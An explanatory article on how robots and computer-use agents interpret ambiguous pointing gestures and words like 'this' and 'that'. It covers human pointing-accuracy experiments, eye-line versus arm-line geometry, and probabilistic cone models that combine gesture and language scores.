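# How AI agents should resolve ambiguous pointing and gestural instructions

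## What a pointing instruction leaves open

A deictic gesture, such as pointing at a cup or touching a button, picks out something in surroundings that two parties share. People often combine these gestures with demonstratives, which are words such as "this", "that", "here" and "there" whose meaning depends on the situation. Every language probably has such words, according to *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction* (Diessel and Coventry, 2020). The referent is the object, place or region that the speaker means.

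Robots now receive instructions of this kind, and so do computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A robot told "bring me that" has to use both the words and the pointing gesture to work out which object the speaker means. An agent in a text editor has the same task when its user circles a paragraph and types "move this up". Researchers call this task grounding, which means linking words and gestures to particular things in a scene or on a screen.

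Words and gestures need each other to make clear what a speaker means. The psychologist Herbert Clark describes putting soap and shampoo on a drugstore counter without the clerk seeing, then pointing and saying, "These two things over here." Without the pointing, the clerk could not have known which things he meant. Pointing without words is hardly clearer. Cooperrider's *Fifteen ways of looking at a pointing gesture* informally defines pointing as "a bodily command to look", and the thing in line with the finger need not be the referent. Someone who points at a car's fuel gauge may be talking about the fuel.

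### Put-That-There

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described an early system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let a seated user move simple coloured shapes around a wall-sized screen by talking and pointing. A magnetic sensor on a watchband tracked the user's arm, and a small white cross on the screen showed where the arm was pointing. The speech recogniser could handle five words per sentence, from a vocabulary of 120.

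In the command "Create a blue square there", the first words specified what to draw, and the drawing routine then waited for a location. When the user said "there", the computer read the position of the cross and drew the square on that spot. Bolt described the spoken word as "functionally a 'when'". The user could pause for some time before saying it, because the computer did not need the location until then.

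To carry out "Put that there", the computer read the position of the cross twice. When the user said "that", it looked up which shape lay under the cross. It read the cross again at "there", so the user's arm had to be pointing at the destination by then. The user did not need to know what the shape was called, since "that" meant whatever the arm was pointing at. Bolt also suggested that the same system could support "make that like that", in which only the timing distinguishes the shape to change from the shape to copy.

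Much of this worked because the computer had drawn every shape itself, and so had an exact record of what was where, and because the programmer had decided in advance how to interpret loose wording. A square without a stated size came out medium, and "to the right of the green square" meant a spot that the programmer thought reasonable. A robot in a kitchen has to detect what is on the counter, and nobody has decided beforehand what "over there" means.

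Pointing is still useful. Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *DeicticVLA*, built a robot controller that accepts words, clicks on the robot's camera image, or both. They built it because users need long descriptions to tell similar objects apart, and such controllers often misinterpret those descriptions. With kinds of object absent from the robot's training, instructions that included clicks succeeded every time, compared with 16.7% of the time for words alone. However, most gestures are less exact than a click on an object and leave more open to interpretation.

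### Six kinds of ambiguity

The following discussion uses two invented examples. In the first, a person points at a shelf with two bottles on it and tells a robot, "bring me that bottle". In the second, a user draws a loop round two and a half rows of a table in a document and types "delete these". Loops, clicks, arrows, underlines and sketches on a screen or image are all called marks. Each interpretation the agent considers is called a candidate, such as the left or right bottle in the first example, or two or three rows in the second.

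Instructions like these can be open in at least six ways:

- which object: "bring me that bottle", with two bottles close to the line of the arm;
- how much of it: "delete these", with half of the third row inside the loop;
- which place: "put it there", with a finger towards a table that has a tray on it;
- which action: "deal with this", with a finger towards a cup lying on its side;
- which gesture goes with which word: "put this next to that", with both points made before the speaker reaches "that";
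- whether the movement was an instruction at all: "that one's nearly empty", from someone who is reaching for the bottle.

Pointing helps with some kinds of ambiguity far more than others. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, collected about 22,000 written instructions for scanned indoor scenes and had annotators judge whether each had a single meaning in its scene. Of the ambiguous ones, 46% named a kind of object that the room held several of, and about 20% had an open verb, as when "deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. The researchers generated many of the instructions to fit these types, so the shares are weak evidence of how common each type is in daily life. Pointing at one of four cups would settle many cases of the first type but would not clarify "deal with". Object and action can also depend on each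 other. In an example from Yeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Ambiguity in Pointing Gestures Using Contextual Reasoning from Large Language Models*, a user asks, "Could you use this to turn off the lights?", and "this" may be a light switch, which needs a press, or a smart speaker, which needs a spoken command.

A pointing gesture can leave its scope unclear, meaning how much it takes in. Philosophers noticed this problem long before it arose in software. Cooperrider recalls Wittgenstein's challenge to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour. The finger does the same thing each time. Quine added that anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. In software, a click inside a table can stand for a word, a cell, a row or the whole table. A mark may even lie outside the thing it selects. One of the commands Bolt imagined was "delete everything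 to the left of this", said while drawing a line down the screen. The line marks only the boundary of what to delete.

Pointing to a place brings a further difficulty because places seldom have sharp boundaries. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where an expression has two or more distinct readings, from vagueness, where a concept has no sharp boundary. The paper's example, "move closer to the table", is both ambiguous and vague when the room contains several tables, because the robot does not know which table is meant or how close to move. "Put it there" is usually vague even when the finger is steady, though this hardly matters when the object is a mug and the desk is empty.

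Bolt's rule was to read the hand at the instant the word was spoken. The follow-up system, described in Schmandt and Hulteen's *The Intelligent Voice-Interactive Interface* (1982), required only that pointing and speaking happen at roughly the same time. If the recogniser caught only "move", the system could complete the command from a simultaneous point at a ship on the map. This looser rule makes speech recognition errors easier to recover from, but it helps less when two gestures come close together. Even after matching a gesture to the right word, an agent still has to work out the object's role. Yanagida and colleagues distinguish the object to move, the goal to put it on, and an object that serves only as a landmark. When somebody clicks on a bottle and asks for "the tea next to this", the bottle is only a landmark for finding the tea.

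Some movements only look like instructions. Cooperrider separates pointing, which a person openly uses to direct someone else's attention, from gazing, turning and reaching, which only reveal where the person's own attention is. Two systems have used cruder tests for pointing, and someone reaching for a drink could pass either one. Schmandt and Hulteen's system checked whether the user was stretching an arm out towards the screen. Yeon and colleagues' system registers the start of pointing when the arm lines up with the same object in three consecutive video frames.

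### An unclear instruction or an unclear view

All six ambiguities concern what the instruction means. An agent can also be in doubt because it has seen or heard badly, which calls for a different response. Sun and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two commands. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if the table holds several apples, and better vision would not resolve it. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" is clear enough, but the robot cannot see under the table from where it stands, so it should move.

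Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested this division on a robot arm with its own camera. They ran nine tabletop tasks with each of four methods, for 36 trials in all. One method chose an object from the first view. Two others could question the user but could not move the camera before choosing. The fourth could look again, ask, or choose.

In five tasks, the right object was in view from the start, but the detail that identified it was partly hidden or hard to read, such as the volume number on one of two books with the same title. The fourth method solved all five by moving its camera, without asking any questions, though it needed sixteen new views to tell the two books apart. The two question-only methods also solved all five, with one question each. In two other tasks, the boxes were in plain sight, but the user had not said which of three medicines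 to fetch. All three methods that could ask got the right answer. The fourth method still had to ask, but moving its camera let it offer the medicines by name, while a fixed-camera robot asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". In the last two tasks, the requested box was outside the first view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. In one of these trials, a fixed-camera robot asked the user to choose among the objects it could see, and the user picked the wrong box.

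A user can therefore often tell the agent what its camera missed, though asking interrupts them, but looking again won't reveal a preference the user hasn't expressed. A question about the visible options fails when the right option isn't among them, which is a reason to look first when that takes little effort. Each method had only one trial per task, so the results illustrate this reasoning better than they measure the gain. The instructions also used only words, without gestures.

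Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, studied pointing with a household robot that often could not see the person speaking to it. The robot used microphones to find the direction of the voice, turned to see the person's arm, and asked a question only if it still could not settle on an object. It did about 2.0 times as well as methods that could neither locate sound nor ask questions when the user started out of sight, and 1.3 times as well when the user was already visible.

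The bottles can produce either kind of doubt. If the arm points at the gap between them, even an observer who knew the exact position of the arm and the shelf could not tell which bottle the person wants, so the robot should ask a clarification question to find out which one they mean. If the arm points squarely at the left bottle but the person's body blocks the robot's view of the hand, the robot may only need to step to the side. The person may also aim badly, and even a perfect view of the arm shows only where it pointed. The doubt about the looped table rows is almost entirely of the first kind. The software has recorded the path of the loop, and studying it longer will not show whether the user wanted the third row removed. Only an agent working from a small or blurred screenshot might benefit from zooming in to check where the rows begin and end.

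### Belief, calibration and overconfident guesses

An agent needs to measure its uncertainty to choose between looking, asking and acting. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the candidates, which add up to one. If a person's arm points at the gap between two bottles, a sensible belief gives half to each, while the left bottle might get nine tenths if the arm points well to the left. The agent can't tell from these probabilities alone why it is uncertain, because a badly placed arm and a badly placed camera can both produce an even split. It also has to judge whether another view could change the probabilities.

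Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. An agent that is 90% sure on a hundred occasions, and picks the right bottle on about ninety of them, is well calibrated. If it is right on only sixty, it is overconfident. A guess is overconfident when the agent acts on one candidate with more confidence than the evidence supports, even if the guess is correct. In a task where the identifying letter was partly hidden, for example, the method that chose from the first view took the correct box, but Liu and Yang marked the choice as unsupported.

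*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a clear case of overconfidence in a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A person who could see a finished pattern told the model, in words without gestures, which of 24 easily confused puzzle pieces to place. The probabilities behind the model's chosen actions averaged 0.97, but only 53% of its placements were correct. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its answers matched its accuracy better. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instruction turns.

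The models' stated uncertainty rose when the instructions became vaguer but barely changed when confusable pieces were present, although those pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Ding and colleagues warn more generally that a model may be confident about an objectively ambiguous instruction and uncertain about a clear one. The puzzle study cannot show whether pointing would correct this. But two similar bottles on a shelf are much like two confusable puzzle pieces, and a robot with the same weakness might assign high confidence to the left one even when the person is pointing between them.

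## How accurately people point and read pointing

Pointing from across a room is harder to follow than touching an object, because the listener has to judge where the line of the arm would end. Psychologists have measured how accurately people point and read pointing without speech, which gives a rough figure for how much error to expect from the gesture alone. They also found that people misread pointing in a consistent direction, which an agent can correct for.

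### Pointing in silence

Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Accuracy in Detecting Referents of Pointing Gestures Unaccompanied by Language*, seated pairs of students side by side, with the backs of their chairs 168 cm from a wall. The wall had a line of 70 small numbered boxes on it, horizontal for six pairs and vertical for another six. One student pointed at a box and held the arm still while the other wrote down a guess. Neither could say anything except "okay". Each student made 120 guesses.

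The guesses were off by an average of 3.5° sideways in the first experiment and 2.5° upwards in the second. In a third experiment, where an experimenter did all the pointing, the eleven guessers whose data counted were off by an average of 2.5° sideways and 1.8° upwards. At a distance of 2 m, an error of 3° is about 10 cm, roughly the distance between the centres of two bottles that almost touch. Single guesses could miss by more than these averages, because errors to the left and right cancel out when averaged.

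Butterworth and Itakura had been more pessimistic in 2000, concluding that people could reliably tell neighbouring targets apart only when these were at least 15° apart, except at the ends of the row. But they used only six targets, and a guess is more likely to be right at the end of a row, where a target has only one neighbour to confuse it with. Bangerter and Oppenheimer used 70 boxes, with no targets near the ends, and found no advantage for the outer targets.

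Their third experiment also tested which parts of the body the guessers needed to see. In half the trials, a board hid the experimenter's head, trunk and upper arm, leaving only the forearm and hand visible. The guesses got no worse, and for some targets they improved slightly, though the researchers could not explain the improvement.

The errors were consistent in direction. Guesses along the vertical line were too high, by 6.2 cm on average in the second experiment. Guesses along the horizontal line were off towards the far side of the pointing arm, as seen by the guesser. An agent that knows the direction and size of a consistent error can subtract it, whereas it could only allow for random error by considering more possible targets.

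### The eye line and the arm line

The upward error arises because the person pointing and the person watching use different lines. In *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, Herbort and Kunde (2015) had 64 students both point and interpret pointing. When pointing, they wore motion sensors and pointed at five heights on a pole 1, 2 or 3 m away. When observing, they looked at side views of a computer-drawn man pointing at a pole and clicked where he seemed to be pointing.

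When the students pointed, they extended an arm and put the fingertip between the eye and the target. A line from the eye through the fingertip accounted for about 98% of the variance in target height, compared with 55% for a line from the shoulder through the fingertip. When the same students judged where the man was pointing, they extended the line of his arm. A model based on that line accounted for 91% of the variance in their answers, compared with 40% for a model based on his eye and fingertip. Both models allowed for people's tendency to guess closer to shoulder height as distance increases.

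People probably point by lining up the fingertip with the target because they can see both and adjust the finger until they match. An observer at the side probably follows the line of the arm instead, because they can see the long, straight arm but would have to imagine the line from the pointer's eye.

The line from a person's eye through the fingertip can meet a target that the line along the arm misses. Suppose a man's eyes are 21 cm above his shoulder, his outstretched arm measures 75 cm from shoulder to fingertip, and he points at a bottle at eye height. To cover the bottle with his fingertip, he raises it to eye height, which puts it 21 cm above his shoulder and 72 cm in front of it. The line from his eye through his fingertip is level, so it meets the bottle at any distance. The line along his arm rises 21 cm for every 72 cm forward, so it passes over the bottle.

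| Distance from shoulder to bottle | Height of bottle above shoulder | Height of arm line above shoulder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 21 cm | 29 cm | 8 cm |
| 2 m | 21 cm | 58 cm | 37 cm |
| 3 m | 21 cm | 88 cm | 67 cm |

If the eyes are a height *h* above the shoulder, the fingertip is a distance *r* in front of the shoulder and the target is a distance *d* away, the gap at the target between the line from eye to fingertip and the line along the arm is *h*(*d* − *r*)/*r*. The lines cross at the fingertip, and the gap grows steadily beyond it. At 2 m it is about the space between two shelves, so a robot that followed the line of the man's arm could fetch a bottle from the shelf above the right one. At 3 m, human observers err less than the table suggests because their guesses drift back towards shoulder height.

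Herbort and Kunde then tried the task with six pairs of real people, with the observer sitting 2 m to the pointer's right. The observers guessed too high at every distance, and their error grew as the pole moved farther away. Combining the eye line for the pointer with the arm line for the observer accounted for about 89% of the variance in the observers' answers. Six pairs is a small sample, but the two lines had already fitted the behaviour of 64 people tested separately.

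The same geometry applies horizontally. The right shoulder is to the right of the eyes, so when someone brings their right fingertip in front of their eye, the arm slants to the left, and a line extended along it lands to the left of the target. Guessers in Bangerter and Oppenheimer's experiment erred in that direction, but Bangerter and Oppenheimer suspected another cause, that guessers were partly lining up their own eye with the pointer's fingertip. Both causes would push guesses the same way in their seating plan, so the experiment cannot separate them.

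The observers also made almost no use of the man's head. Raising or lowering his arm by 10° moved their answers by 27 cm at a distance of 2 m, but tilting his head by 10° moved them by only 0.1 cm. The tilt was visible, since six other students judged from the head alone where he was looking and their answers followed it. Observers therefore seem to disregard the head when they can see an arm.

### Knowing the rule helps only a little

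Explaining how people point only partly corrects observers' errors. Herbort and Kunde (2016), in *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures*, tested this with 36 pairs of people, split into three groups of twelve pairs. In one group, the researchers told the observers that most people put the finger on the line between eye and target, told them to ignore the arm, and gave them a diagram. This cut the error by only about 25%. Seven of the twelve observers later mentioned the eye line when describing how they did the task, and their guesses were 11.6 cm too high on average. The other five guessed 20.6 cm too high on average, no better than people who had received no advice.

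Changing how people pointed also helped. When pointers in another group rested their head on their shoulder, which brought the eye closer to the line of the arm, observers misread them less at 2 and 3 m. In a second experiment, with 18 pairs, the error fell by nearly half when pointers looked at the target and then closed their eyes before pointing. They raised their arm less when they couldn't see their fingertip. Asking pointers to imagine a stick that extended the arm to the target made no reliable difference.

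The researchers offer some reasons why people never correct the habit. Most pointing succeeds anyway, because the objects are far apart or the words make the target clear. When it fails, people blame the vagueness of pointing in general, or each other. The arm is also hard to ignore, even for someone trying to. Only this last reason is specific to human eyesight. A program that has located the eye and the fingertip can draw the line between them as easily as any other, so an agent can follow that line even though people struggle to.

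### Where the observer stands

Pointers and observers have different tasks and different viewpoints, and either difference might explain the mismatch. *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures* (Herbort, Krause and Kunde, 2020) separated the two in virtual reality. Twenty-four women both pointed and interpreted pointing, and in each role they saw the scene either through the pointer's eyes or from 3.5 m to the pointer's right. Viewpoint mattered far more than role. Through the pointer's eyes, the women followed the eye line in both roles. From the side, they roughly followed the arm line for height in both roles, but neither line described their sideways judgments well.

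In a comparison close to the example above, when the women looked through the pointer's eyes, they raised the virtual arm by about 17° to point at a spot near eye height on a screen 2 m away. Seen from the side, an arm at 17° seemed to them to point 34 cm higher, so they would have misread their own gestures by about the height of a shelf.

People interpret pointing using both the direction of the arm or finger and the position of the fingertip against the background. In *The observer's perspective determines which cues are used when interpreting pointing gestures*, Krause and Herbort (2021) found that the fingertip's position counts for more as the observer's view gets closer to the pointer's, so someone looking over the pointer's shoulder reads the gesture partly as the pointer does.

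Height and sideways direction also affect each other. *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space* (Krause and Herbort, 2024) analysed the judgments of 22 people who watched a virtual pointer from behind his shoulder or from his right side. From behind, an upward point looked higher when the arm was turned to the right than when it was turned to the left. When one person judged the same gesture several times, guesses further to the right also tended to be higher. People's readings therefore often scatter along a slant, and a correction that treats height and sideways direction separately will miss part of that scatter. The pull towards shoulder height did not appear everywhere, and from some positions the readings became more extreme with distance.

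### Pointing across a kitchen table

All of these experiments used a straight arm and a deliberate point. People giving household instructions point less neatly. In *An Empirical Study on Pointing Gestures Used in Communication in Household Settings* (2025), researchers at Jagiellonian University in Kraków had 34 Polish adults teach a human assistant about kitchen objects on a table and direct the assistant in filling a fruit bowl. The participants stood about 50 cm from the table and could speak and gesture freely but not touch anything. The researchers used a human assistant so that participants would not adapt their gestures to what they thought a robot could understand.

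Two coders reviewed 476 videos of fifteen participants. Fourteen of the fifteen mostly pointed with one hand. Nine mainly used the index finger and six the whole hand, and each person tended to keep to one style. The number of pointing gestures varied much more, from 40 to 312. Every participant combined gaze with at least 81% of their pointing gestures, and nine did so with all of them, though participants sometimes looked at the assistant instead of the object.

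The study recorded how people pointed but not whether the assistant could tell what they meant, so it does not show whether a whole hand is harder to read than a finger. An open hand does complicate the eye line, because it has no single tip to line up with the eye. Participants also often leaned forward as they pointed, which moves the eye and the shoulder together. The sample was young and mostly female, everyone spoke English as a second language, and the tasks required pointing, so the counts do not show how often people would point by choice. Each person's style was steady, which is the more useful result for a household robot because it could learn over a few days whether its owner uses a finger or a hand.

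### Adding words and repairing mistakes

People seem to know that pointing gets worse with distance, because they talk more when the target is farther away. In *Using Pointing and Describing to Achieve Joint Focus of Attention in Dialogue* (Bangerter, 2004), pairs identified targets in displays that both people could see, placed at arm's length or 25, 50, 75 or 100 cm farther away. Only some pairs could point, and they relied more on pointing and less on language as the display came closer. Pointing mainly replaced descriptions of where the target was, which suggests that speakers used it to draw attention to a region. An agent should treat the extra words that accompany pointing at a distant target as evidence about the referent, not as a repetition of the gesture.

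Distance also affects the choice of demonstrative, though the effect is less clear-cut. In experiments reviewed by Diessel and Coventry, English speakers used "this" more for objects within reach and "that" more for objects beyond it, consistent with the traditional near/far account. The review also covers work that treats demonstratives mainly as social tools for managing what two people attend to together, and concludes that space and social interaction both matter. The listener's position and attention can affect the choice, as well as the speaker's. So "that bottle" should make an agent slightly more confident that the speaker means the further of two bottles, but the word hardly helps if both are equally far from the speaker.

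In an experiment by Barnard, May and Salber, described by Bangerter and Oppenheimer, people followed video instructions to move shapes on a screen. They made more errors, took longer and replayed the clip more often when the instructor pointed and said "put this left of the square" than when the instructor named the shape to move. The video may have made the pointing harder to see, but an agent watching through a camera has the same problem.

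Speakers also rely on listeners to catch misunderstandings. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs argued that speakers and listeners establish a reference together. The speaker proposes a way of picking something out, the listener accepts it or signals trouble, and the two revise it until both believe the listener has understood. They try to keep their combined effort low, so a quick "that one" with a loose wave of the hand can be a sensible start if the listener can easily ask "the tall one?" and the speaker can easily say no. Bangerter and Oppenheimer apply this to pointing. People choose between words and gestures according to the effort each takes, including the effort of repairing a misunderstanding, so they are unlikely to rely on pointing alone when it is barely accurate enough.

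In an unpublished survey that Herbort and Kunde mention, 70% of 89 people said they had had problems with pointing. Herbort and Kunde have seen people respond to a failed point by describing the object, moving to the other person's position, or blaming the other person. Some of the Kraków participants paused in the middle of a gesture or pointed again at the same object, apparently to make themselves clear or because they were unsure. A speaker may also keep an arm raised until the listener responds. The silent experiments prevented nearly all of this, so their error figures describe a listener's first reading, before either person could correct it.

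### What an agent should copy and what it should correct

An agent reading a person's gesture should start from the line between the eye and the fingertip. Herbort and Kunde likewise advise that systems that recognise pointing need a model of how people point, and that human observers are a poor guide to this. Some robot software still extends the line of the arm, as observers tend to do. Sassali and Pieters (2025), in *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, locate targets on a flat work surface by extending the line from shoulder to wrist. A line that runs too high meets a table or floor too far away, and Wnuczko and Kennedy found in 2011 that human observers overestimate the distance of targets on the floor. The shoulder and wrist may be the only joints a camera can see clearly, and the error is small close to the hand because the two lines cross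 at the fingertip. At 2 or 3 m, however, the choice of line can decide which object the robot picks.

The eye line describes how people point when they are looking at the target and trying to be accurate. The experiment with closed eyes suggests that someone who points while looking elsewhere, perhaps at the robot, will hold the arm lower, so the true target will be somewhere between the two readings. An agent that can see the head can check for this, using evidence that human observers mostly ignore. But gaze is no more exact than pointing. In work by Gale and Monk that Bangerter and Oppenheimer cite, people judging where someone else was looking were off by an average of 3.8° sideways and 2.6° vertically.

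Human listeners are a better model for what an agent should do after its first interpretation. They treat pointing at something distant as marking a region, use the speaker's words to choose within it, and expect to be corrected. The precision they need depends on what else is nearby, since an error of 10 cm is harmless when the next bottle is a metre away. Studies of people interpreting robots have reached a similar conclusion. *That and There* (2019), on how people judge pointing by robot arms, bases its design principles partly on which alternatives are available and whether they are "significantly further away".

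A robot that points at an object to ask "this one?" has to reverse the rule and aim its arm at the object, because the user will probably be watching from the side and mentally extending the line of the arm. If the robot had the proportions of the man in the example and instead lined up its camera and fingertip with a bottle 2 m away, the user might well think it meant the shelf above.

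## Working out what a physical gesture refers to

Most robot systems follow roughly the same steps to estimate which candidate a speaker is pointing at. They find the speaker's joints in a camera image, draw a line through two of them and widen it into a cone. They then score each candidate by its angle from the line, combine that with a score for how well it matches the speaker's words, and scale the results into probabilities that add up to one. Some of the numbers in this calculation are guesses, and the answer can depend on them.

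### From a camera image to a belief

Programs such as MediaPipe find a person's eyes, shoulders, elbows, wrists and finger joints in ordinary video, and a depth camera measures how far away each one is. The agent also has to decide when to read the gesture, because a hand on its way to one object sweeps past others. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) describes a robot system that combines pointing with speech and waits until the index finger is fairly straight and the fingertip has moved slowly for three observations in a row.

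Two joints define a line, but a line has no width and would miss most of the objects people point at. Agents therefore use a pointing cone, the region around the line that probably contains the referent. The simplest cone treats every object within, say, 15° of the line as a candidate and excludes the rest. People don't seem to interpret pointing that way, since viewers in *That and There* accepted targets that were not much farther from the line than the best one.

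A cone with a soft edge comes closer to this. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, describe a robot that searches for objects using a standard method for planning under uncertainty. It scores each candidate with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

*g* = exp(−*θ*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *θ* is the angle between the pointing line and the direction from the hand to the candidate, and *σ* is the spread, which sets how quickly the score falls. A candidate on the line scores 1, one at an angle of *σ* scores 0.61, and one at 2*σ* scores 0.14.

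The agent also needs a score *w* for how well each candidate fits the words, which usually comes from a VLM or other language software. It multiplies the two scores for each candidate and divides by the total for all candidates:

belief in candidate *i* = *g*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / (*g*₁*w*₁ + *g*₂*w*₂ + …)

Suppose a person points toward two bottles on a shelf and says "bring me that oil". The left bottle is 4° off the line of pointing and the right one is 12° off. The spread is 8°. The right bottle looks more like oil, so the words fit it better, by 0.7 to 0.3.

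| | Left bottle | Right bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the line | 4° | 12° |
| Gesture score | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Word score | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Belief | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The gesture alone would have given the left bottle 0.73. The words bring that down to 0.54, not much better than a coin toss.

The result also depends heavily on the spread. With a spread of 4°, the left bottle's share rises to 0.96. With 16°, it falls to 0.35, and the right bottle scores higher. The switch happens at about 8.7°, so a designer who chooses between 8° and 9° without measuring the spread is deciding which bottle the agent selects. He and colleagues also let designers weight the cues by raising each score to a power before multiplying. For the gesture, this is equivalent to changing the spread. Halving its weight, for example, has the same effect as multiplying the spread by about 1.4.

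### How large the errors are in ordinary video

To set the spread, a designer needs to know how far the target usually is from the line. He et al. measured this on YouRefIt, a dataset with 4,221 examples of people pointing at something while describing it. They compared four lines, all ending at the wrist, with a cone built around the average of the three that start at the eye, the shoulder and the elbow. The cone widens as those three lines diverge.

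| Pointing line | Mean error | Equivalent miss at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Eye to wrist | 24.4° | 1.36 m |
| Nose to wrist | 23.2° | 1.29 m |
| Elbow to wrist | 20.2° | 1.10 m |
| Shoulder to wrist | 17.0° | 0.92 m |
| Average of three lines | 14.4° | 0.77 m |

Even the best of these would often miss by more than the width of a shelf. The cone also overlapped the target most often, in 89% of examples, compared with 86.5% for the line from shoulder to wrist. That comparison is less fair because the cone's opening could vary, while the single lines had a fixed opening of 15°.

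The eye line came last, although experiments found that people pointing carefully line up the fingertip with the target by eye. This is partly because He and colleagues used the wrist instead of the fingertip, since software finds the wrist more reliably. For a man with an outstretched arm and his fingertip at eye height, the wrist is about 5 cm below the fingertip, which tilts the eye line down by roughly 5°. That leaves most of the 24.4° unexplained. Many people in ordinary video probably point with a bent arm and less care. When someone faces the camera, the eye and wrist can also lie close together in the image, so an error of a few pixels changes the line's direction a lot.

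No single line was best in every case. The line from elbow to wrist often did best for low targets but ran too high for raised ones, and the line from nose to wrist sometimes worked better among clutter. Averaging the lines helps because some of their errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel out. The line from eye to fingertip is still the better starting point when an agent can see both clearly, but an average is safer with rough video.

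These errors are large enough to change which of the two bottles a robot should bring. If they followed the Gaussian formula, a mean error of 14.4° in a flat image would correspond to a spread of about 18°. The left bottle's share would drop to 0.34, and a robot that used this spread would bring the bottle on the right.

Working out what someone is pointing at remains difficult even at short distances and with depth cameras. *Solving Visual Object Ambiguities when Pointing* (Jirak, Biertimpel and colleagues, 2019) reviews an earlier robot-arm system that was 99.4% accurate when errors of up to 15° counted as correct. Its accuracy fell to about 55% when the limit was 5° and 20% when it was about 3°. Another system distinguished two cans well when they were more than 3 cm apart, but smaller gaps led to ambiguity. For their own tests, Jirak and colleagues varied the difficulty by placing coloured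 cubes 10 cm apart, 5 cm apart, touching, or partly overlapping in the robot's view. An accuracy figure means little without such details about the surrounding objects.

### Deriving the spread from the eye and finger

Lu and colleagues calculate a separate spread for every point in the scene by modelling how small errors arise when a person aims. A fixed spread treats near and distant targets alike.

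Lu and colleagues' model starts with the person's view of a possible target. According to the vision studies they draw on, people misjudge a target's direction by about 0.044 radians, or 2.5°, and its distance by about 4%. The model treats both errors as Gaussian, calculates how they would change the direction from the fingertip to the target, and then adds the robot's error in measuring the finger. Since the speaker's face may be outside the picture, the model assumes that the eye is at a constant, average offset from the hand.

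When the finger is directly between the eye and the target, the result is simple. An error in judging distance moves the imagined target along the same line, so it has no effect on the finger's direction. An error in judging direction does matter, and the spread seen from the finger is about

2.5° × *d* / *r*

where *d* is the distance from eye to target and *r* is the distance from fingertip to target. With the fingertip 70 cm from the eye, a target 1 m from the eye has a spread of 8.4°, while one at 3 m has a spread of 3.3°. In centimetres the order reverses, with about 4 cm at 1 m and 13 cm at 3 m. A cone that starts at the fingertip with one fixed angle is therefore too narrow for close targets or too wide for distant ones.

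For each point in the scene, the system compares the finger's measured direction with the direction toward that point. Because the spread differs between points, the formula must also divide by the spread. Otherwise, points with a wide spread would score too high because they are compatible with almost any gesture.

A VLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, uses the words of the instruction to draw a box round each possible referent and give each one a confidence score. Other software trims the box to the outline of the object. The system multiplies the VLM's confidence by the gesture score at every point within the outline, keeps the highest product for each candidate, and scales these products to add up to one. Using the highest product means that a long table is not marked down when someone points at its near end, a metre from its centre. It also lets the same method handle places, such as a patch of worktop.

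### What the words and the gesture each contribute

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 100 real scenes, with distances from 20 cm to 3 m. Some scenes had ambiguous words, some had ambiguous pointing and some had both. The full system chose the right object in 83% of scenes, compared with 51% without the word scores and 46% without the gesture.

The system ranked the correct object among its top two candidates in 95% of scenes. In 12 of the 17 scenes it got wrong, the correct object was second, so one good question could have identified it. In one robot trial, the system scored two bottles at 0.54 and 0.41, almost the same split as in the invented example.

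Replacing the eye-and-finger model with one that scores candidates by their distance from the pointing line gave 76% accuracy. Replacing it with a Gaussian with a spread of one radian (57°) gave only 58%, because a cone that wide barely distinguishes between candidates. With 100 scenes, a seven-point gap could be partly due to chance, but the gaps of 32 and 37 points from removing a whole cue could not.

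The full system and the version that used distance from the line differed more in the quality of their probabilities than in their accuracy. Lu and colleagues measured this quality with negative log-likelihood, which penalises a system for giving the right object a low probability. The full system averaged 1.17 and the simpler one 2.91. If these are natural logarithms, the right object typically received a probability of about 0.31 from the full system and 0.05 from the simpler one. This difference would have little effect on an agent that always picks the top candidate, but an agent that uses the probabilities to decide whether to ask would do much worse with the simpler model.

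Accuracy also depended on how the VLM supplied its word scores. When the researchers overlaid numbered marks on the image and had the VLM choose among them, accuracy was 77%. With a grid it was 40%, worse than ignoring the words. Lu and colleagues suggest that such overlays lose fine spatial detail.

The VLM's confidence is the least reliable number in the system. Lu and colleagues use it only as a relative weight and did not calibrate it, because that would take a very large set of labelled examples. In the bottle example, suppose the words justify a confidence of 0.7 in the right bottle but the VLM outputs 0.95. The belief in the right bottle then rises from 0.46 to 0.87, which makes a near tie look like a safe choice. The VLM in the puzzle study was even more overconfident than that.

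### Whether words and gestures err independently

Multiplying the two scores is correct only if, for a given referent, an error in the gesture makes an error in the words neither more nor less likely. Lu and colleagues assume this conditional independence, as do He and colleagues, who list the assumption among their system's limitations.

There is some evidence that words and gestures fail separately. Adding one to the other raised accuracy from about 50% to 83%, which could not have happened if both always failed in the same scenes. But Lu and colleagues deliberately included scenes where only the words or only the pointing was unclear, which makes the errors look more separate than they might be in a kitchen. A direct test would take many instructions with known referents and check whether the pointing error is larger when the words mislead.

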